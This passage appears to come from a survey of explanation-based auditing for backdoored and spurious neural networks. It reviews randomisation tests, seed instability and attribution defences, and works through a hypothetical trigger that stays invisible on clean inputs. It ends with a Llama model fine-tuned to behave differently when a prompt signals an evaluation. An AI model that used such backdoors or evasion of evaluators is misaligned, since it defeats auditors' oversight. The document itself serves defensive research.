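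Binder and colleagues also argue that a good explanation should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so its score should stay near zero. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to survive. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size. By their theorem, if the weights above are random, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to the next unit. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around some layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the outputs for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. The explanation stayed nearly the same, which accurately reflected how little the model had changed.

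Binder and colleagues' other evidence comes from a test that changes the image instead of the model. They blurred the regions each method scored highest and recorded how far the model's output fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. A method can therefore be good at finding what a given model relies on and still do badly in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the model's parameters, but they recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether randomising the parameters changes the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

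Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for model parameter randomisation test) averages explanations over 50 slightly altered copies of each input to remove noise before the comparison. Efficient MPRT avoids measuring similarity altogether. It randomises the whole network and calculates

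q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where e is the original explanation, ê is the explanation after randomisation, and ξ is the entropy of the scores, a measure of how disordered they are. A random network should have a more disordered explanation, so a higher q is better.

These revisions changed the ranking, putting guided backpropagation ahead of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The explanations from all ten methods changed to some extent when the network was randomised, so every method passed if the test is treated as yes-or-no, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. The revised tests are not very dependable either. Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of the original and both revisions on a scale where 1 is perfect, and every result fell between 0.52 and 0.74. Researchers still use the original cascade, with adjustments. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for instance, leaves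 out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings.

### Why passing is weak evidence for security

A method that fails these tests is a poor choice for detecting tampering. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of the image classifier VGG16, which normally hold about 124 million of its 138 million parameters. For SplitLRP, one of the methods tested, the rank correlation between the explanations before and after was about 1.00. A monitor that compared SplitLRP explanations by rank correlation could therefore miss the replacement of most of the model's parameters. The SSIM between the same explanations was 0.45 to 0.56, which did show a change.

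Passing the randomisation test proves much less, because randomising a network changes it far more than an attacker needs to. Even large changes can leave explanations similar to the originals. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) re-initialised only the last layer of a network and found that the rank correlation between the new and original explanations was still 0.30 for the gradient and for integrated gradients, and 0.49 for a method that removes one feature at a time. An attacker who adjusts a small share of the weights and tries to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour should change the explanations much less.

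Randomisation and training on shuffled labels also wreck the model's accuracy, so anyone who ran the altered models on a few labelled images would notice that something was wrong without computing an explanation. Neither test includes the kind of attack that ordinary testing misses.

The gradient of the small ReLU model from the first section would pass a randomisation test, but the attacker's added term does not change that gradient on any clean input. Passing the test shows that some change in the parameters affects the explanation, but security requires that the attacker's particular change affects it on the inputs the auditor uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that a method can pass both the parameter and label tests and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

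### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The second requirement is stability under harmless changes. The simplest is retraining the same network on the same data with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices in training such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers ten times each with different random seeds, on tasks such as rating film reviews and recognising diabetes from hospital records. They explained the predictions with input gradients, with attention (the weight that some networks give each word) and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. Accuracy varied far less, with an average standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points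 for one of the two types of network. In one example, two networks classified a review correctly and confidently while attending to completely different words.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, used a stricter measure. They computed explanations of the same images for two versions of a network, then trained a simple classifier to tell which version each explanation came from. If its accuracy is M, the consistency of the two versions is

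C = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|

The consistency, C, is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For two MNIST networks that differed only in their seed, the classifier was right 97.3% of the time, so C was 0.054. The table shows the average consistency of explanations from SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, when the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout setting varied.

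| Model | Task | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Network without convolutions | Digits | 98.1% | 0.07 |
| Convolutional network | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 99.4% | 0.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| Three DenseNet-121s voting | Chest X-rays | 80.8% | 0.34 |

Consistency can be zero even when two models' explanations have a lot in common, because a classifier can separate them by a small difference that occurs in every image. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect model changes with the drift monitor of Mougan and colleagues, which also trains a classifier to tell old attributions from new ones. That monitor works because the model stays fixed. After a harmless retraining, it could raise an alarm almost every time.

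The support vector machine, an older type of model whose training has a single best solution, like that of linear regression, shows that the problem is not inherent in SHAP. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, found the same contrast in text. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, to separate news from opinion articles, and different seeds gave similar accuracy but variable explanations. A logistic regression on hand-built features was slightly less accurate, but its explanations were identical every time.

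The most systematic study of language models so far is *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* by Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026). They fine-tuned 200 models on each dataset, changing only the seed, and then selected models whose accuracy did not differ significantly. For texts on which all of these models agreed, they generated explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the words. They then correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others.

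Explanations were almost perfectly stable across models on a very simple task, in which every text in one class contained the name John and every text in the other contained James. The models all reached 100% accuracy, and their explanations highlighted the name. The researchers then replaced James with a random word, so only the absence of John identified the second class. The correlation between explanations for that class fell to around 0.7, because no single word identified it and each model's explanations spread small scores over the text differently.

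The problem is worse than the 0.7 correlation implies for an auditor who has only one old model and one new one. Averaging cancels out the peculiarities of individual models, so a model resembles the average more than it resembles any other model. If all pairs of models have the same correlation r, each model's correlation with a large average is about √r. A correlation of 0.7 with the average therefore corresponds to about 0.49 between two models.

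Stability also varied between realistic tasks. Explanations were more stable for distinguishing astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, where the vocabulary reveals the class, than for distinguishing news from opinion. Within the news task, they were more stable for one class than for the other. A threshold that suits one task or class can therefore be wrong for another. Explanations varied across the 200 models for each dataset even though those models all started from the same pretrained weights.

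### Whether the models or the explanations differ

Watson and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from the models, not from the explanation methods. They measured how well the explanations predicted the effect of altering the inputs, and how much small changes to the inputs altered the explanations. Neither measure of quality was closely related to consistency, with correlations of 0.4 and −0.3. They reason that if the explanations are faithful, the models themselves must differ.

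That conclusion is conditional, but they also have more direct evidence. They compared convolutional networks trained on MNIST with different seeds and found that the final layers were very similar but the convolutional layers were not. The networks reached the same answers through different internal features, so their explanations should differ.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes the related argument that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose a medical dataset contains two nearly identical blood pressure readings. One model may rely on the first reading and another on the second, with equal accuracy. A ranking must then either change between the models or misdescribe at least one of them. In an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order, and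 the order of the worst pair was close to random.

In a security check, a more faithful explanation method may therefore not reduce false alarms. It would correctly detect that the new model works differently from the old one, but the auditor still would not know whether an attacker or the random seed caused the difference.

### Setting a threshold from clean retrainings

An auditor can respond by measuring the ordinary variation first. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a randomisation test on a weather-forecasting network, comparing the trained network's explanations with those of five randomised networks, and those five with one another. The trained network resembled the random ones less than they resembled each other, so the difference exceeded the normal variation between random networks. To detect tampering, the auditor needs the equivalent for trained models, which is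 a set of retrainings known to be clean.

The following numbers are invented. An auditor keeps a trusted image classifier as the reference and retrains it 20 times on trusted data with different seeds. For each new model, the auditor computes the explanations of the same 500 clean images and takes one minus their average rank correlation with the reference. The 20 distances, in order, are:

0.31, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36, 0.37, 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53, 0.58

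The 20 clean distances have an average of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The auditor sets the threshold at the largest of them, 0.58. The distance for the next clean retraining is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 21st among all 21 distances, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the threshold, a false alarm rate of about 5%.

Now an attacker poisons the data for the next retraining. The backdoor hardly affects clean images and raises the distance by 0.03, so a run that would have been at 0.42 is at 0.45. Six of the 20 clean models are further from the reference than that, so the poisoned model's distance doesn't stand out. If the backdoor added 0.03 to each of the 20 clean distances, only one would cross the threshold. The check would therefore catch about 5% of attacks, no better than its false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold to 0.44 would catch this model, but it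 would also flag seven of the 20 clean ones.

Retraining many times could solve the problem, but explaining more images would not, because most of the variation comes from retraining rather than from the choice of images. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.03 at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 85 models trained on the trusted data and another 85 trained on the suspect data. Training that many models is feasible for a digit classifier but not for a large language model. The test also assumes that the backdoor affects the explanations of clean images, and the small ReLU model shows that this is not always true.

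Another option is to reduce the variation. Keeping the inputs fixed is an easy first step. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, 37% of feature pairs were unstable when the test data varied along with the seed, compared with 23% when the test data stayed fixed. Madhyastha and Jain averaged each network's weights over the course of training. In one of their experiments, this cut the difference between the attention patterns of different seeds by about 60%, and on most tasks it reduced accuracy little or not at all. A developer would have to train both the reference and every later version this way.

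The auditor can also compare explanations in coarser units, such as families of features or regions of an image. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) trained several types of network to plan delivery routes, using four seeds for each type. The most important stop was the same for two seeds only about half the time. The most important family of features was the same 95 to 99% of the time for one type of network, but only about 63% of the time for others in a harder setting. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that correlations between rankings of image regions stayed stable across seeds, even though the underlying attribution maps can vary.

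Coarser units should reduce false alarms, but they can also hide an attack. If a backdoor depends on a few pixels, its effect may disappear in the total for a large region. Smaller regions could expose it, but the variation between seeds would increase again.

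## Looking for a backdoor or spurious signal when the trigger is unknown

An auditor who does not know the trigger usually has only clean inputs to explain. The hypothetical backdoor in the retraining example shifted the explanations of clean images by 0.03, too little to stand out, and some backdoors would not shift them at all.

### A backdoor that clean images never activate

Suppose an attacker adds this term to an image classifier's score for one class:

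10 · max(0, t₁ + t₂ − 1.5)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the brightness of two pixels in a corner of the image. Both are 0 (black) in every clean image and 1 when the attacker adds the trigger. On a clean image the sum inside the brackets is −1.5, so the term adds nothing and its gradient is zero. Raising only one pixel to 1 brings the sum to −0.5, so the term still adds nothing. With both pixels at 1, the term adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the score.

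Integrated gradients with a black baseline reveal the trigger only in images that contain it. Along the path from the baseline to a triggered image, both trigger pixels rise from 0 to 1. The term is inactive for the first three-quarters of the path, then has a slope of 10 for each pixel over the last quarter. The average slope is 2.5, so each pixel gets a score of 2.5, and together they account for the 5 points. On a clean image, both pixels stay at 0, so both get a score of zero.

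An ordinary linear weight of 2.5 on each pixel would also add 5 points, but it would show up in the gradient of every clean image.

SmoothGrad adds noise to the image, but at a common setting this noise is very unlikely to switch the term on. The setting uses 50 noisy copies, with a noise standard deviation of 15% of the input range. To switch the term on, the sum t₁ + t₂ would have to land about seven standard deviations above its average, which has a chance of less than one in a trillion per copy.

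A white baseline would reveal the trigger, because a white image contains both trigger pixels. The path from white to the clean image starts where the term is active, so each trigger pixel gets a score of −2.5. But the auditor would have found the trigger by luck, and a trigger that combined bright and dark pixels could be missing from both the black and white baselines. Trying every pair of pixels in a 224 by 224 image would take about 1.26 billion tests, and most triggers have more than two pixels.

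This example is the worst case for the auditor, since the term is completely inactive without the trigger. Training on poisoned data does not guarantee that a backdoor will be this inactive. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) reports that some backdoors in Gemma, a language model from Google, seemed to alter the model's internal features even without the trigger, mainly when the attacker had left the labels of the poisoned examples correct. Only experiments can show whether such changes are large enough to detect.

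### Planting signals in X-rays and dog photographs

The best-known experiment on this problem concerns spurious signals rather than deliberate backdoors. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-rays. They tested whether explanations would reveal this to her.

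The researchers used three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. In each task they planted a signal that predicted a single class. The signal was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. They trained a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50, using five copies with different seeds for each condition.

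They then checked that each network had learned what they intended. For a signal that predicts class j, they took clean images that the network did not assign to j, added the signal, and computed

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to j

A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. Researchers measure the success rate of a backdoor in much the same way.

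An auditor should be able to learn more from a spurious network's explanations of clean images than from a backdoored network's. In the paper's example, the tag appears on every pre-puberty X-ray in the training data. A network can fit such data without learning what those children's hands look like, so it may do badly on clean X-rays of them. An attacker who plants a backdoor, by contrast, poisons only some of the data so that the network also learns the real task.

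### Confirming a signal that the user suspects

For feature attribution, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure from the randomisation tests. They computed four values:

- Detection compares the spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with a "true" map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the spurious and normal networks' maps of clean images. A high value is bad, because the maps then give the user no reason to suspect the spurious network.
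- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of images containing the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal network may then look spurious.
- False alarm against truth compares the normal network's map of an image containing the signal with the true map. A high value is again bad.

The table gives the results for the tag.

| Measure | Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
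|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hand | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Knee | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | Hand | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Knee | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| | Dogs | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Hand | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | Knee | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| | Dogs | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
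| False alarm against truth | Hand | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| | Knee | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| | Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The detection rows support the paper's positive finding that an attribution map will usually highlight a visible signal if the user suspects it, explains images that contain it, and asks about the class the signal predicts. This procedure fails for the blurred background, where detection was only 0.13 to 0.35.

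However, the maps of normal networks often highlight the tag as well. For integrated gradients on hand X-rays, the similarity to the true map was 0.67 for the spurious network and 0.46 for the normal one, which is a useful gap. On dog photographs, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.79 and 0.77. For the plain gradient on dog photographs, the normal network scored higher than the spurious one, at 0.76 against 0.71. A bright patch over the tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the tag, unless the user can compare the map with that of a network known to ignore it.

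Some of these false alarms may be accurate explanations, because a network can respond slightly to an unfamiliar signal without depending on it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to the training data of a network that recognises emotions in speech. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average AUC of 0.92. Explanations for a network trained on the original recordings also gave some weight to a cough. The paper's explanation is that the cough did affect that network's scores a little, since its training data contained very few coughs.

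Results with planted backdoors are also mixed when the trigger is visible. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) pasted trigger patches into 100 photographs and tested how well 16 attribution methods located them. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Five other methods beat the edge detector on average, but most only modestly.

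Someone who already suspects a tag can test it without an explanation method by pasting it onto clean images and checking whether the predictions change. Unlike a heat map, this test measures the dependence directly, and Adebayo and colleagues used it to certify their networks. Attribution is more useful for suggesting what to test. SpRAy, for instance, sorts heat maps into clusters so that a person can look at the unusual ones. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), it has uncovered a classifier that used photographers' watermarks to recognise horses. Nobody had to suspect the watermarks beforehand, but a person still had to judge whether each unusual cluster was a problem. The images also had to contain the watermarks, whereas an auditor looking for a backdoor often has no images that contain the trigger.

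### Whether clean explanations differ more than usual

Only the cause-for-concern rows apply to an auditor who has just clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from these rows that attributions do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. The results for guided backpropagation fit this conclusion, since the spurious and normal networks' maps had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75. For the other three methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps of clean images did differ between the two kinds of network. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, and a low value on this measure is supposed to be a good sign.

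The paper does not report the similarity between two normal networks. If they also score about 0.35, an auditor learns nothing about the tag from a score of 0.35. The researchers trained five normal networks per condition, so they could have measured this. The paper instead compares the scores with those for pairs of random noise images (below 0.00023) and pairs of natural photographs (below 0.005).

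A study of chest X-rays gives a rough answer. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of network twice, with no planted signal, and compared the two networks' maps. The SmoothGrad maps had a similarity of 0.176 for networks that detect collapsed lungs and 0.270 for networks that detect pneumonia. The maps from Adebayo and colleagues' spurious and normal networks were more alike, at 0.39 for hands and 0.33 for knees.

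The two studies used different images and networks, and Arun and colleagues kept the signs of the attribution scores, which can lower the similarity. Even so, their result makes it plausible that ordinary retraining changes the maps as much as learning to rely on a tag does. The 2022 paper's practical conclusion would then be right for a different reason, because the engineer might well see a difference between the two maps of a clean X-ray but could not tell whether it mattered.

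For the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the similarity between spurious and normal networks on clean images was lower for the blurred background than for the tag in all three tasks, at 0.22 to 0.38. This is odd because blur was also the signal that attributions were worst at locating. Relying on blur may change how a network processes the whole picture, or the difference may be chance variation between networks.

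Adebayo and colleagues also note that the false-alarm similarity is usually higher than the cause-for-concern similarity, as it is in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table. They infer that attributions are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn of a real defect. But the two measures use different images. Both networks' maps of an image with a tag may outline the tag's sharp edges, which alone would make the maps more similar. The comparison doesn't measure how often either error occurs.

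### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV, the standard concept activation method. For hand X-rays, the concepts were the parts a radiologist inspects to judge a child's age, such as the wrist and finger joints. A radiologist labelled 325 images for each concept, and the researchers repeated the calculation 100 times to avoid being misled by chance.

When the planted signal was included in the list of concepts, TCAV detected that spurious networks relied on the tag or the stripes, but it struggled with the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than attribution. When the comparison covered only the medical concepts, a KS test found no significant difference between the scores of spurious and normal networks for any of the signals. This does not prove that the scores were the same, but an auditor could not use the result to identify a spurious network.

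Automatic concept discovery did not solve the problem. ACE, one such method, cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts, so the user doesn't have to propose any. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Training-data attribution worked for all three signals, including blur, but again only when the user chose a test image that contained the signal. For those images, more of the training images ranked as most influential contained the signal when the network was spurious than when it was normal. On clean test images, spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly. The rankings came from influence functions applied to a simpler linear model that imitated the network.

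One common measure of quality is the share of top-ranked training examples that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose for the spurious networks because the signal and the class were correlated in the training data. The increase could even reassure a user who did not know about the signal.

### What 200 people decided

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw predictions with one type of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

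| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

In the study, participants who received no warning did not conclusively reject the spurious classifier, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected it.

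The medians suggest that the explanations had some effect even without a warning. Participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious classifier one point below the normal one, while the control group gave both a 4. The paper marks these lower ratings as statistically significant. Participants who saw training examples seem to have become more sceptical in general, since they gave both classifiers a 3.

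With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the spurious classifier's median rating was one point behind whether or not participants were warned. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show small effects, so the warning may still have helped. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company relying on such reviewers could easily have deployed the spurious classifier.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

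Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain information people can't see. They trained a second classifier to predict from one explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The score has a basis in information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average error, measured in bits, is

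loss = 1 − D(explanations from normal networks, explanations from spurious networks)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for this equation to hold, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

To account for ordinary variation between networks, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each signal, all from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind, using new images. A quirk of one network would not help on this test, so to score well the classifier had to find a difference that set spurious networks apart in general.

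The networks classified simple computer-generated shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signal was a small square in one corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in the hardest case, which is clean images from classes unrelated to the signal.

| Dataset | Signal | Integrated gradients | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
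| dSprites | Square | 0.590 | 0.860 | 0.578 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.689 | 0.829 | 0.596 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.610 | 0.707 | 0.652 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.000 | 0.615 | 0.562 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 0.997 | 0.844 | 0.636 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.984 | 0.645 | 0.566 |

Every score is above 0.5. Integrated gradients on 3dshapes identified spurious networks almost perfectly, although the researchers could see no sign of the signal in the heat maps. Integrated gradients also did well on dSprites, with scores of 0.837 to 0.901 on clean images from the class that the signal predicted.

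A perfect explanation might have done worse. Cardozo and colleagues simulated heat maps that marked exactly what each network was using. On clean images from unrelated classes, both kinds of network should use only the shape, so these heat maps gave no information and the classifier scored 0.492. Real networks must therefore differ in more than their use of the signal. Learning the signal seems to change the features they use for other classes too.

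The results also cast doubt on SSIM for comparing maps. For the square on 3dshapes, the cause-for-concern similarity was 0.828, which would normally suggest similar maps, but the classifier told them apart every time. A simulated heat map of pure noise had a similarity of 0.996, whereas Adebayo and colleagues found values close to zero for noise. The scale of the scores in the maps may explain the disagreement. If the scores in two maps are tiny compared with the constants C₁ and C₂ in the SSIM formula, the result is close to 1 whatever the maps contain. A rule of thumb from one study therefore can't be used to interpret a similarity of, say, 0.35 from another.

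The experiment does not show the auditor how to find an unknown signal. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each signal, using 70 networks that relied on the signal it had to detect. An auditor who could produce those networks would already know what to look for. The method would be much more useful if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could recognise a network that relied on something else, but these scores do not measure that.

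### Backdoored networks among normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, came closer to the auditor's situation. They called a network abnormal if it differed from a reference set of normal networks, and tested whether explanation methods gave different explanations for the two kinds.

The methods detected stark abnormalities but struggled with subtler ones. A backdoor like the one in the worked example is as subtle as possible on ordinary images because it stays inactive. Reliance on a spurious feature is more likely to affect how a network handles ordinary images, so a method that detects spurious signals may still miss an attacker's backdoor.

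The methods also generally failed to identify the inputs that made a network misbehave, such as images containing a backdoor trigger. Most attribution methods likewise had trouble locating the trigger patches that Casper and colleagues used.

Some defences nevertheless depend on backdoors leaving traces in the explanations of clean images. One is NeuronInspect, which *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes as needing only the network and a few correctly labelled images. It computes heat maps for every class, measures properties such as how sparse and smooth they are, and looks for a class that stands out. The method relies on the heat maps for the attacker's target class looking alike from image to image. In the worked example, the trigger pixels have a score of zero on every clean image, so there would be no trace of the trigger for it to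 find.

### Waiting for the trigger

Recent defences that use attribution mostly inspect inputs as they arrive, so the trigger is present during an attack. Several papers on these defences report more success than Denain and Steinhardt found. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a film-review classifier whose backdoor trigger was the meaningless word "tq". In a review containing it, "tq" had a much higher score than any ordinary word.

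Attribution can also identify the trigger after another detector has flagged an input. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text. The detector flagged all 500 prompts that contained the trigger and 2.6% of clean ones, and attribution then identified the trigger word in 499 of the 500. The detector was less accurate on a second model, BLIP, where it flagged 92.4% of attacks and 9.93% of clean inputs.

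*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect AUC on several backdoored language models, including a harder target trained to hide the difference between clean and triggered inputs from detectors that look at internal activity.

Patches and odd words are easier to locate than some other triggers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tested four image backdoors, including WaNet, which slightly warps the existing image instead of adding an object. When the trigger was present, the attributions highlighted the backdoor in all four cases. But the paper warns that tests based only on patches don't cover backdoors like WaNet.

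A high attribution score also does not prove that a feature controls the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with a backdoor that makes them answer in French. Some features near the output had high scores because they helped produce French, but changing them did not necessarily control the backdoor.

These defences can protect a model in use if they run on every input and act before the output does any damage. Before the first attack, however, a buyer can't use them to check whether a model is safe.

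### Searching without clean images

An auditor can also try to construct the trigger. Feature synthesis methods start from an image, often random noise, and repeatedly adjust it to raise the score of a chosen class. This could work on the two-pixel example. If both pixels start at random brightnesses between 0 and 1, their sum exceeds 1.5 one time in eight, and following the gradient then produces the trigger. With ten pixels and a threshold of 9.5, the chance of starting above the threshold falls to about one in four billion. Real backdoors may be easier to find, since a network may respond to part of a trigger.

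Casper and colleagues tested nine such methods on a network with 12 backdoors. The triggers included patches such as a smiley face, objects such as a fork, and whole-image styles such as jaguar fur. The researchers showed the synthesised images to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did better than chance, but none helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked for the styles. A real auditor would have a harder task, with no list of options and no assurance that a trigger exists.

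A backdoor must be present in the model's parameters even when no clean input activates it, so the parameters are another place to look. In the worked example, the multiplier of 10 and the threshold of 1.5 are part of the model whatever image it receives. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a language model's weights, and sets its detection threshold at the highest score from a group of clean models. This caught every backdoor in the paper, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained more gently than the others. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the method flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. It needs clean fine-tuned models for comparison, and for one model family, Qwen, the threshold depended on only one clean model.

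## The same poisoning tested on a linear model and a language model

Shakhovska and colleagues make the strongest recent case for explanation-based checks. They support their proof about clean predictions with poisoning experiments on a linear text classifier and a language model. The linear model's explanations drifted further as the attack grew stronger, but the language model's explanations did not reveal the backdoor at any attack strength.

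Their proposal is to trust a model only under conditions in which both its predictions and its explanations pass a test. They call this range of conditions the competence envelope. The prediction test uses 90% label sets like those in the graph experiments, and the model fails if the share containing the correct label, known as coverage, drops below 88%. The explanation test uses an attribution profile φ, a list with one number per input feature, and compares it with a reference profile φ₀:

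S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, so S is 0 when the two profiles are proportional. The model fails if S, the attribution drift, exceeds 0.20.

### The separation theorem

The first section gave the theorem's main conclusion, which concerns checks that use only the inputs, correct labels and outputs in the data used to approve a model. The full statement also covers the explanations and the accuracy after deployment. Choose any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½. There is then a trusted model f, a compromised model f′, a set of approval conditions and a set of deployment conditions such that:

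- every check of this kind gives the same result for f and f′;
- the explanation's fidelity, 1 − S, is 1 for f and at most 1 − β for f′;
- f′ is less accurate than f after deployment by at least γ.

The proof constructs such a pair in the same way as the earlier two-feature example, from a feature v that is zero throughout the approval data. The trusted model gives v no weight, and the compromised model gives it a weight W:

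s′(x) = s(x) + W · v(x)

The two models' scores, s and s′, are identical on the approval data, so a test that wrongly flags the trusted model 5% of the time will also flag the compromised one 5% of the time, no matter how many examples it uses.

The gradients differ by W in the entry for v. If f is linear and its weights form a vector of length ‖w‖, the cosine similarity between the two gradients is

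‖w‖ / √(‖w‖² + W²)

With ‖w‖ = 3 and W = 4, this is 3/5, so S is 0.4. A larger W brings the similarity as close to zero as the proof requires. After deployment, v equals 1 in some inputs, which raises their scores by W and changes enough predictions to reduce accuracy by γ.

In a numerical check on synthetic data, Shakhovska and colleagues set W to 8. Both models had an accuracy of 0.824 on the approval data. When v became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 0.409.

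### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to testers who take their inputs from the approval data. A tester who can choose inputs could set v to 1 and see the output jump. If a linear model has 6,000 features and returns its score, 6,001 well-chosen queries reveal every weight without access to the model's internals. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a model behind a vendor's interface against this failure before deployment, but this holds only if testers are limited to inputs from the approval data.

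Choosing inputs helps much less when the trigger is a rare combination. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves a limit for testers who choose each input based on earlier answers. In the worst case, every new input has the same small probability ε of activating the trigger, so m queries find it with probability at most mε. If one input in a million activates the trigger, a thousand queries have at most a 0.1% chance of finding it.

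*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) similarly argues that when models can respond to signs of being tested, good behaviour in a test shows only that a model belongs to a group of models that behave alike in that test. As an example, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama language model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one.

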